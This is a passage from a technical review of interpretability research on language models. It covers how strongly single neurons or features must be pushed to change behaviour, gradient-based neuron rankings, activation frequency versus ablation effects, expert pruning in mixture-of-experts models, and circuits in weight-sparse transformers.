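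One angle doesn't capture every reason that text can get worse. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, suggest that pushing the residual stream damages coherence because the stream carries many features at once, so the push also amplifies unrelated ones. They identify a narrower target, three attention heads that govern persona and style. *DPN-LE*, a study of editing personality in language models, reports that neurons linked to personality also carry general knowledge, and that existing methods of changing personality lower overall performance.

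Some interventions do little measurable harm. Park and colleagues ran seven benchmarks with each model set to a mild sell bias, to neutral and to a mild buy bias, and no score changed by more than 1.6 percentage points. Stronger settings could do more harm.

### Whether gradients find these neurons

Liu goes further and claims that ranking neurons by gradient, as most of the studies so far did, favours neurons that wreck the text and misses the ones that control behaviour. One reason is that a neuron with a long **v** tends to have a large gradient but also a small budget, so it reaches collapse at a lower dose.

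The other reason is that a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose the margin is 4 logits, and pushing neuron A by *t* lowers it by 0.02*t*². The gradient at *t* = 0 is zero, so A appears to have no effect, but a push of 16 lowers the margin by 5.1 and flips the answer. Pushing neuron B by *t* lowers the margin by 0.1*t*, so B has the larger gradient, but a push of 16 lowers the margin by only 1.6.

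The language and arithmetic neurons fit this pattern. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few per cent by gradient, and the arithmetic neuron ranked last of 61 candidates. In another comparison, on Qwen2.5-3B, the top 20 neurons by gradient included none of four known controllers, while Liu's method found all four. Those four may have been easier for Liu's method to find, because it starts by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, which is also how Liu generally found controllers in the first place.

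Other studies have used gradients to find useful neurons, which contradicts the claim that gradients generally point away from them. Arora and colleagues found the capital neuron with RelP. Yavuz also started from a gradient ranking, and some of the top-ranked neurons could flip an answer alone. Park and colleagues used gradients to narrow down the candidates in all five models, then pushed each remaining candidate by different amounts and kept the one that gave the most accurate control. Since they tested only neurons that passed the gradient screen, they can't tell whether they missed better ones.

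Liu, Li and Wu also found mixed results in an earlier paper, *Perturbation Probing* (2026), which compared three gradient methods with their own ranking of neurons, based on how activations change between two versions of a prompt. In Qwen3-4B, intervening on the top ten neurons from their ranking lowered the logit gap under study by 56%, compared with 41% for the best gradient method. In Llama, the gradient methods did better.

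Liu makes the claim only for next-token gradients, not for integrated gradients or gradients computed over a whole reply. Gradient rankings evidently find some neurons that can control behaviour and miss others. A researcher who searches using only gradients can therefore conclude that a behaviour needs several neurons when one would be enough.

### What a count of one means

A larger push can lower the count, and one strongly pushed neuron can move the residual stream as far as many weakly pushed ones. In the example with B = 50, a dose of 16 to one neuron adds a vector of length 32 to the residual stream. Suppose ten neurons in the same layer also have directions of length 2, all at right angles. Pushing each of them by 5 adds ten vectors of length 10, whose sum has length √10 × 10, or about 32.

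Pushing one neuron and pushing several move the model's activations in different directions, so the behaviour may respond differently. More neurons are not always better either, since Liu found that giving several controller neurons the same large push together could make the text collapse. A study that reports only how many neurons it changed leaves out the size of the push, which can vary just as much. The single-neuron studies also measure that size in different ways.

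| Study | Change in behaviour | Push to one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Names the state instead of the capital | 0 to 2 times its own activation |
| Chawla and Dhiman | Replies become more distant | 30% to 40% of the residual stream's length |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Buy bias becomes neutral | −11.44 in units of activation |
| Liu, Qwen3-4B | English becomes Chinese | About 34% of the residual stream's length, at the trigger |

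We can't compare the push in Park and colleagues' row with the others without knowing the lengths of the residual stream and the neuron's direction. The most comparable measure would be the push's length as a share of the residual stream's length, reported with the tokens that received the push.

Even when the dose is reported, a successful push may reveal little about what the neuron usually does. In the example, an ordinary activation of 1 would turn the residual stream by about one degree, while the trigger requires about 17 degrees. Liu found that most controllers are almost at right angles to the residual stream before the push, so their usual contribution along **v** is small. Liu interprets such a neuron as selecting a behaviour that later layers can already produce. On this view, the neuron in Qwen3-4B makes the model write Chinese but contains little of the model's knowledge of Chinese.

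A commenter on *Do we need sparsity afterall?* objects that sorting even random neurons by gradient should turn up a few with large effects. A comparison with ten or fewer random neurons only partly addresses this objection.

A researcher can check whether a push resembles anything the model does by itself by comparing it with the neuron's activations on ordinary text. The language neuron experiment would be evidence of how Qwen3-4B normally chooses a language if the neuron reached the same activation whenever the model wrote Chinese unprompted. If the neuron never came close, the experiment would show only that later layers respond to an unusual input. The capital neuron in Llama gives better evidence of a normal role, since no change exceeded its own activation. Ruling out a steady background signal like the one in Yavuz's capital experiment would still require a content-matched control.

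## Whether the number of units or their activation frequency predicts the effect

Two sets of ten neurons can receive the same dose but differ in how often their neurons are active on ordinary text. Either set can matter more, because tests differ in how much weight they give to how often a unit is active. The frequently active set might matter more because the model uses it more, or the rarely active set might because its neurons do something specific.

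### How each test weighs frequency

Suppose unit *i* is active on a share f_i of tokens, and zeroing it costs e_i at a typical token where it is active. The cost could be a fall in the margin or a rise in the model's prediction error. Where the unit is silent, zeroing it changes nothing, which is exact for learned features and ReLU neurons and roughly true for SiLU neurons. If the costs of different units add up, then for a set of units S

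$$\text{average cost over a corpus}\approx\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,e_i,\qquad \text{cost at one token}\approx\sum_{i\in S,\; i\ \text{active}} e_i.$$

| Units zeroed | Activation frequency | Cost of each where active | Average cost over the corpus | Cost where all of them fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rare units | 0.001 | 2 | 0.02 | 20 |
| One common unit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Averaged over the corpus, the common unit appears 2.5 times as important as the ten rare units together. On a prompt where all eleven fire, zeroing the rare units has 200 times the effect of zeroing the common one. A study of damage to general performance measures something like the corpus average, while a study that chooses prompts to elicit one behaviour measures something like the effect on prompts where the units fire.

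The corpus average also doesn't show whether the rare units fire together. If they always do, 0.1% of tokens lose 20 logits each, and if they never do, 1% of tokens lose 2 logits each. The average loss is 0.02 logits in both cases, but if the model's answer leads by 6 logits, it changes only when the units fire together.

Unlike zeroing a unit, adding a fixed amount to its activation adds the same vector to the output whether or not the unit would have been active. Activation frequency therefore doesn't change the size of the intervention and can predict its effect only indirectly, for instance if frequently active units tend to have longer output vectors. Multiplying the activation by a constant is more like zeroing, since neither changes an inactive unit.

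Mean ablation, unlike zeroing, also changes units that are silent. Suppose a unit is active on a fraction f of tokens, with an activation of 10 when it is active and 0 otherwise. Its mean activation is 10f, so mean ablation lowers the activation by 10(1 − f) where the unit is active and raises it by 10f where it is silent. The average size of the change is 20f(1 − f), which is about 0.02 when f is 0.001 and 5 when f is 0.5. If the unit is always active, mean ablation changes nothing, whereas zeroing lowers the activation by 10 at every token. Mean ablation therefore has the largest average effect on the activations of units that are active about half the time, while zeroing has the largest effect on those of units that are always active.

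All of this assumes that the units' effects add up. If joint effects are 80% of the sum, as in Yavuz's patched groups, the ten rare units have a joint effect of 16 instead of 20, which changes little. Strong redundancy could change the ranking. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) similarly criticises common methods of choosing which experts to delete, because they score each expert separately and ignore interactions.

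The effect of removing a unit also varies between tokens, so a single effect size per unit is a simplification. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, zeroed learned features in Gemma models at several tokens each. About two thirds of the variance in the measured effects came from differences between tokens for the same feature. The feature's activation strength and the token's position explained almost none of that variation. Researchers usually measure a feature at the token where it fires most strongly, and the effect there may be a poor estimate of its average effect.

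### Frequent features also make bigger changes

In Noël's measurements, features that fired more often also tended to contribute more to the residual stream when they fired, which makes frequency hard to separate from the size of the change. The median length of the vector removed by zeroing was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. If zeroing the frequent features does more damage, this could be because it changes the residual stream about four times as much.

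Adjusting for the size of an intervention can reverse a conclusion about its effect. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's features with equally rare features from a partly random dictionary. Removing the trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of removing the random ones, but about 1.69 times the effect per unit of length removed. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same features and data.

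Dividing by length may not fully remove the influence of size, because Noël measured effects by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of the change when changes are small. The adjustment still shows that comparing the raw effects of rare and frequent units partly means comparing small and large interventions.

### Activation densities in Gemma 2

*Do we need sparsity afterall?* compared the activity of the 100 most influential neurons in Gemma-2-2B with that of all its neurons. It ranked neurons' influence by difference in activation times gradient for the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

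| | Top 100 neurons | All 239,616 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which the neuron is active | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Average peak, in standard deviations of the neuron's activation within a prompt | 7.95 | 4.13 |

The influential neurons were active slightly more often than average, but their peak activations were nearly twice the average. This is evidence that a neuron can strongly affect one answer without being rarely active.

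The evidence is limited because the densities come from a handful of short prompts about Dallas, Texas and Austin. A neuron that responds to Texas would activate often in those prompts but rarely in a large body of text. The ranking also favours neurons whose activations differ a lot between two prompts, and these neurons tended to have higher peaks (correlation 0.39), so the selection method could explain part of the difference in peaks. The peaks of the top 100 neurons also varied widely (standard deviation 11.62), so a few extreme neurons may account for much of the average.

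The same experiment shows that the number of units alone is a poor predictor of the effect. Patching the top 100 neurons moved the margin by 11.06 logits towards "Sacramento", while the random control moved it by 0.05.

### Steering with features that never fired

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that the effect of adding a feature doesn't depend on how often it fires. It measures the smallest dose of a learned feature that raises a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Of the 75 features tested from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 59 never fired on a reference set of 99 similar prompts. Only two of the 75 failed to produce the ten-point rise at any dose, so at least 57 of the silent features worked. Zeroing a feature would have had no effect on a prompt where it was silent.

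Khan and colleagues kept only features that had already changed the model's output in a preliminary test, so the sample was not random. They had also selected features that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that so many never fired. They may have measured activity differently when selecting features than when counting how often they fired.

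The paper does not report whether frequency predicts the required dose. It has a paragraph headed "Activation-frequency baseline", but the measure there is the change in refusal rate at a dose of 1. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, this change had a rank correlation of −0.34 with the required dose. The average similarity between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary had a somewhat stronger correlation, at −0.44.

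Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing a feature in a crowded part of the dictionary also pushes its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a dose of 4 along one is also a dose of 2 along the other. When the neighbours promote the same behaviour, the required dose falls, and intervening on one feature may act much like intervening on several. The correlation between crowding and required dose reached −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B but was only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it disappeared among the features that worked in Qwen3-8B.

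*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether a feature's activation frequency predicts how consistent its effect will be across contexts and how much it will disturb other features. Duan added 300 features, one at a time and with a coefficient of 1, to each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Predictions based on properties such as the feature's direction, its direct effect on the logits and the features that fire alongside it did better than predictions from frequency alone. The average gain in rank correlation ranged from 0.19 in Gemma to 0.45 in Llama.

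Those targets mostly describe side effects, so the result doesn't show whether frequency predicts the size of the main effect. Duan also excluded features that almost never or almost always fired, and measured frequency at the last token of 2,048 texts. A feature with a frequency of 0.001 would fire on about two of those texts, so its measured frequency would be very rough. Both choices would make frequency look like a weaker predictor than it is.

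### Responding to a concept and producing it

Researchers often choose features by looking at the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, showed that this can select features that are nearly useless for steering. They began by multiplying each feature's direction by the model's final matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted directly on the output. They then gave each feature two scores:

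- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear among those 20.
- The output score measures how far a strong push on the feature raises the best-placed of the 20 in the model's actual predictions, after a neutral opening such as "In my experience,".

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering with this feature didn't move the text towards the concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

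In a random sample of 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Arad and colleagues then steered with the features and counted how often the promoted tokens appeared in a short continuation. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Depth explained only part of this difference, since features with higher output scores also worked better within the later layers.

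The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. But when Arad and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, they got higher scores than the published ones even without selecting features. Compared with that run, selecting features raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 21%).

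Neither score measures activation frequency. A feature that fires only on "primary" can have a high input score even if the word is rare. The experiment shows that what activates a feature does not reliably predict its effect on the output. How often the feature fires is even less specific information, so it would be surprising if frequency alone predicted the effect well.

### Whether frequently used experts matter more

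Activation frequency is easy to measure in a mixture-of-experts model, because the router's choices show exactly when each expert is active. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tests whether an expert's utilisation rate, the share of tokens that the router sends to it, predicts the damage from removing it. The three models tested have many experts per layer, and for each token the router picks eight of them in OLMoE-1B-7B, four in Qwen1.5-MoE and six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

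At each of 200 token positions per layer, the experiment compared the increase in loss from removing the active expert with the highest utilisation rate with the increase from removing the active expert with the lowest. Each expert was removed on its own. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a higher loss means a worse prediction.

The table shows the average difference between the two increases, divided by its standard deviation. A positive number means that removing the more frequently used expert did more damage.

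| Model | First layer tested | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

By convention, even 0.2 counts as a small effect. None of these results was significant after correction for the number of tests, and the sign varied between layers. Three other statistics were no better as predictors: the size of an expert's output, how much its activation varies, and the average weight the router gives it.

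The experiment is stronger evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one. The confidence intervals extend about 0.14 on either side, and the last two results for DeepSeek would be significant without the correction. Engmann and colleagues argue that their test could have detected a real effect, because they found one of 0.23 in OLMoE's last layer with the same method when they ranked experts by the router's weight at that token.

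The argument is weaker than it looks, because the control would also count as noise under the standard used for the main results. Those results had to pass a second statistical test as well as the first, and an effect of 0.22 for the variation in an expert's activation in Qwen was dismissed on that basis. The control, the router-weight effect, is almost the same size, and its p-value of 0.019 in the second test also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01.

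### Removing one to seven experts in OLMoE

Engmann and colleagues also varied the number of experts they removed. In OLMoE, they removed up to seven of the eight active experts at one position in one layer, starting with the expert that had the highest router weight. The table gives the average rise in loss over 500 positions, with layers numbered from 0 to 15.

| Layer | 1 expert removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | 5 removed | 6 removed | 7 removed |
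|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.214 | 0.290 | 0.354 | 0.403 | 0.431 |

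The number of experts removed predicts the effect well within the last layer, where each additional removal raises the loss, but poorly across layers. Removing one expert in layer 15 raised the loss as much as removing seven in layer 9, and removing seven in layer 15 raised it about 20 times as much as removing seven in layer 7. A loss increase of 0.431 lowers the correct token's probability by about a third, while an increase of 0.083 lowers it by about 8%.

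The effect varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. With seven experts removed, the median rise was below 0.02 in every layer. But in the last layer, layer 15, the rise was at least 2.6 at the worst 5% of positions, and a rise of 2.6 divides the probability by about 14. A researcher who tested only one token could therefore conclude that the last layer's experts hardly matter or that they matter a great deal, depending on the token.

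Part of the difference between layers comes from how much removing one expert changes the residual stream, which was about 41 times as much in layer 15 as in layer 0. This change grows similarly with depth in Qwen1.5-MoE, but its router weights don't become a clearly better guide to damage in the last layer. The size of the change therefore can't fully explain why router weights are a better guide in OLMoE's last layer. The experiment removed experts from only one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that OLMoE could work with only one expert in every layer.

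### Why deleting rarely used experts can still work

Engineers often shrink mixture-of-experts models by permanently deleting the least-used experts. According to *FN-Prune* (2026), frequency of use predicts the damage well enough that quality falls smoothly when engineers delete a moderate share of the experts. Engmann and colleagues attribute such successes to redundancy, arguing that in most layers deleting nearly any choice of experts would be harmless.

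Another possible explanation is that Engmann and colleagues compared experts only at tokens where both were active, which tests whether frequency predicts *e*, the damage from deleting an expert at a token where it is active. The average damage over the corpus depends on *f* times *e*, so it also varies with the activation frequency *f*. Suppose deleting either of two experts does 0.01 of damage at each token where it is active, and the router uses one on 20% of tokens and the other on 2%. The average damage is then 0.002 for the first and 0.0002 for the second. Frequency predicts this tenfold difference, even though both experts have the same *e*.

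Methods for scoring experts differ in how much an expert's activation frequency affects its score. Some of the methods described in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* add up the size of an expert's output over all the tokens where it is active, so frequently used experts score higher. Others average over those tokens, which removes most of the influence of frequency. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) notes that averaging helps keep experts that are rarely active but contribute a lot when they are.

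Some rarely used experts do seem to matter. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) measured how often DeepSeek-V2-Lite used its experts on mathematics problems. A few handled a large share of the tokens, and most of the others were active on less than 2%. Removing the least-used 25% of experts still reduced performance on mathematics benchmarks by more than 10%. One reason may be that a single wrong digit can spoil a long calculation, so an expert that is important for only a few tokens can affect many answers.

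*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) compared equal-sized sets of experts and also found that activation frequency was a poor guide to which experts matter.

### Sets matched for count and frequency

Two sets of units that match in number and activation frequency can have different effects when ablated. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes corrects itself while researchers steer it. Ablating 26 learned features linked to self-correction greatly reduced the behaviour. The researchers then ablated three random sets of 26 features with similar activation frequencies and strengths, using the same prompts and random seeds. Self-correction rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Because the sets were about equal in number, frequency and typical activation strength, the difference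 must come from which features they contained.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared sets of neurons matched on the size of the change in activation instead of on frequency. The researchers identified neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose activations distinguish one language from the others, and replaced their activations with their average on the other languages. They then shifted the same number of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The random shifts did about 1% as much damage to the target language, and damaged other languages equally. Because a standard deviation is a larger absolute change for some neurons than for others, the two sets may still have changed the residual stream by different amounts.

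### An experiment that would separate them

Both comparisons hold count constant, so neither shows how the effect changes as count or frequency varies. No published study appears to vary the two independently. A suitable experiment could use one model and one kind of unit:

1. Measure every unit's activation frequency on a large corpus, with a stated threshold, and sort the units into bands such as 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and above 10%.
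2. From each band, draw many random sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 units in the same layer.
3. Add a dose to each set in two ways, once with the same push for every unit and once with the same total push for every set.
4. Zero the same sets, and record both the average cost over the corpus and the cost on prompts where all the units in a set are active. For rare units, this requires extra sets of units that tend to fire together, because 16 random ones may never do so.
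5. Repeat everything with units that rank highly for their effect on a particular behaviour, since random units may do too little for any pattern to show.

Zeroing units that activate often also tends to cause larger changes, so the analysis would have to compare sets of units whose zeroing removes vectors of similar length, or move activations only part of the way to zero.

If the effects of zeroing individual units add up and don't otherwise depend on activation frequency, doubling either the number of units or their frequency should double the average effect over the corpus. On prompts where every unit is active, only the number of units should matter. If the intervention instead adds a vector of fixed total length, neither should matter much, and the remaining differences between sets of units would come from the vector's direction.

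## Models trained with mostly zero weights

Each neuron in a dense model reads from and writes to every coordinate, or channel, of the residual stream, so even a circuit of 200 neurons has a huge number of connections. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which each neuron has only a few connections. They report circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text equally well.

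### Keeping the weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, usually have eight layers, and are trained on Python code generated by other language models. Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then keeps the largest entries in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become non-zero again if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the number of non-zero weights, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

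Gao and colleagues also limit activations, generally keeping the largest quarter at each location in the model and setting the rest to zero. The limit on weights is far stricter.

### Pruning to a target loss

The circuits come from 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. It might have to close a string with a single or double quote, or decide whether a variable is a set (continue with `.add`) or a string (continue with `+=`).

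A node in these circuits is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight connecting two nodes. One neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues do the following:

1. They give every node an on/off switch that applies to all prompts and token positions. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text.
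2. They train the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise a combination of the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on.
3. They search for the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. At that loss, the correct token typically gets a probability of about 86%.
4. They count the edges between the remaining nodes and take the geometric mean over the tasks.

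At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact made performance on the tasks collapse.

### The circuit for closing a string

The smallest published example has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It chooses the closing quote in five steps:

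1. The opening token is either `("` or `('`, and the model marks which one it is in two residual channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it classifies them.
3. Each neuron writes its result to a separate residual channel.
4. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's channel to decide which earlier token to look at, and copies the classifier's value from that token to the end of the string.
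5. The head writes this value to a fifth residual channel, where its sign favours one closing quote or the other.

Only two of the 12 nodes are neurons. Three are the attention head's query, key and value channels, and the other seven are apparently reads from and writes to the five residual channels listed in OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the neurons and attention channels to the rest of the model.

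Other circuits are less tidy. A model chooses between closing a list with `]` and `]]` by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens and comparing the average with a threshold. The researchers' description covers six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network. It leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges.

The simplified description still led to a correct prediction. If the model takes an average, a longer list should dilute the signal, and the unpruned model did start closing nested lists with a single bracket when the lists were long. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

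### What sparsity costs

Reducing the number of non-zero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding neurons and channels while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale these models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

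Training on more text generally improved the sparse models' predictions but enlarged their circuits. In the dense model Pythia-1b, the number of neurons needed for verb agreement fell during training, so longer training doesn't have a consistent effect on circuit size. However, the sparse-model study counted edges across many tasks, while the Pythia-1b study counted neurons for one task.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as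 efficient as dense ones.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

Because of this cost, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with a pair of maps called a bridge before every attention and MLP block. One map converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and the other converts it back. The training objective rewards accurate conversion, and it also rewards hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other for matching the dense model's predictions.

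Bridges let researchers choose an intervention in the sparse model and apply it to the dense one. In a sparse model bridged to a four-layer dense model, the researchers picked a residual channel that classifies quotes. They measured how its activation differed between a single-quoted and a double-quoted string, converted that difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string. As they scaled up the added difference, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

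The second example used a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. After `return True`, pushing this channel towards its value after `while True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Both interventions change one node in the sparse model, but the bridge turns that change into a vector that can affect every channel in the dense model. Gao and colleagues note that a bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder. Changing one node is therefore like changing one learned feature, and gives little evidence of how many of the dense model's own neurons would be enough to change its behaviour. The evidence is also preliminary because it comes from two hand-picked channels and one dense model.

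Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models use the same kinds of circuit, so that the more readable sparse models can guide research on dense ones. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that this is hard to test. They trained models to predict steps in formal proofs, then compared circuits from dense models with circuits from models in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections. It was high for the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but fell sharply once they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Low overlap doesn't rule out a shared algorithm, since two models can carry out the same steps in different components.

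### Whether the dense baseline was fair

The 16-fold comparison depends on whether the dense model's circuits were as small as they could be. The method of choosing nodes seems reasonably fair, because learned switches found much smaller circuits than a gradient ranking did, and the researchers retuned the pruning settings for every combination of model and task. But the comparison with gradient rankings did not include RelP, the method that shrank neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, so a better ranking might still shrink the dense model's circuits.

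The choice between counting edges and counting nodes is a bigger problem. Suppose a circuit has 10 neurons, 20 residual reads and 20 residual writes. In a dense model, every neuron connects to all 40 reads and writes, which makes 400 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model connects to only two reads and two writes, there are 40 edges. The sparse circuit has a tenth as many edges, but both circuits have 50 nodes, 10 of which are neurons.

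The pruning method adds to this difference because it removes only nodes and keeps every edge between the remaining ones, so a dense circuit may include many weights that the task doesn't need. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal, and it would probably help the dense model more.

Counting nodes would remove only part of dense models' disadvantage, because many of the nodes are residual channels. In Llama 3.1 8B, counting output coordinates instead of neurons made the circuits that Arora and colleagues found about 100 times larger. In a weight-sparse model, each neuron writes to only a few channels, so counting channels enlarges the model's circuits much less.

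The factor of 100 doesn't show that dense models have smaller circuits, because Gao and colleagues already include neurons among their nodes, and the models and tasks are different. Their result is still good evidence that a person has far fewer connections to trace in a sparse model. Even in Llama, a verb-agreement circuit described by its connections needed about 100,000 of them. But Gao and colleagues' result doesn't show that changing a dense model's behaviour takes 16 times as many neurons.

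A fairer test for that question would switch only neurons on or off, leave the residual stream whole, and prune both models to the same task loss. Nobody appears to have published this test or measured the smallest set of units that flips a weight-sparse model's behaviour.

### Replications

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), the replication closest to the original, counts nodes instead of edges. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a similar task with two names. For choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. Counting edges therefore doesn't fully explain the sparse models' advantage, which varies between tasks.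 Drori's nodes include writes to the residual stream, so the objection about residual channels applies too.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from a dense model instead, GPT-2 Small. They replaced each weight matrix in its attention and MLP blocks with a product of two sparse matrices, then fine-tuned the non-zero entries. Each unit is an intermediate value between the two matrices, computed from a few inputs and contributing to a few outputs. They compared the result with a model trained from scratch to be sparse, which had the same number of non-zero weights and almost the same loss (3.44 against 3.45).

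On two of the four tasks, the converted model and the sparse-trained model needed broadly similar numbers of edges. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits did almost no damage or even improved performance, while ablating the converted model's circuits still damaged it. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training the sparse model did. Training a sparse model from scratch may therefore not be necessary to get circuits with few edges.

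However, the comparison is a weak test of the original method. About a third of the weights in both models were non-zero, compared with about one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also chose units by gradient, a method that may have missed smaller or more important circuits in the sparse-trained model.

In a separate test, one sparse matrix was split exactly into two dense matrices. The dense versions needed more edges than the sparse one for the same effect, even though they computed the same thing. The number of edges needed therefore depends partly on which matrices are used to represent the model's computation.

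### Small circuits that the model may not use

Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the model it came from. One test used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. A small circuit that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the original model performs it the same way.

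Individual nodes can also play a different role in a circuit than in the complete model. In one circuit for the task with two names, a node was negative on female names, but in the complete model it was positive on male names. In a pronoun circuit, the attention head no longer attended specifically to the name and instead averaged over every token.

The pruning prompts for the two-name task always paired a male and a female name, and the pronoun had to match the first name. A circuit could therefore succeed on these prompts by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points. Many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss failed almost completely on same-gender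 prompts.

Normalisation may make circuits look smaller than they are. Removing most nodes reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up what remains. A few nodes can therefore have a large effect, even if the complete model uses many more. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits needed to reach the same loss were much larger.

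Most of these tests set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values, so the failures may not fully apply to their circuits. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but using them also raised the number of nodes for the pronoun task to around 100. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass a stricter test, in which removed nodes take values from random training text. Their reverse test shows that the circuit's nodes matter to the model, but it can't show that those nodes function the same way when the other nodes are removed.

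Drori criticises the pruning method but does not settle whether weight-sparse training produces simpler models. It is still untested whether circuits in sparse models would be smaller than those in dense models if a more faithful method were used.

### Explaining one weight at a time

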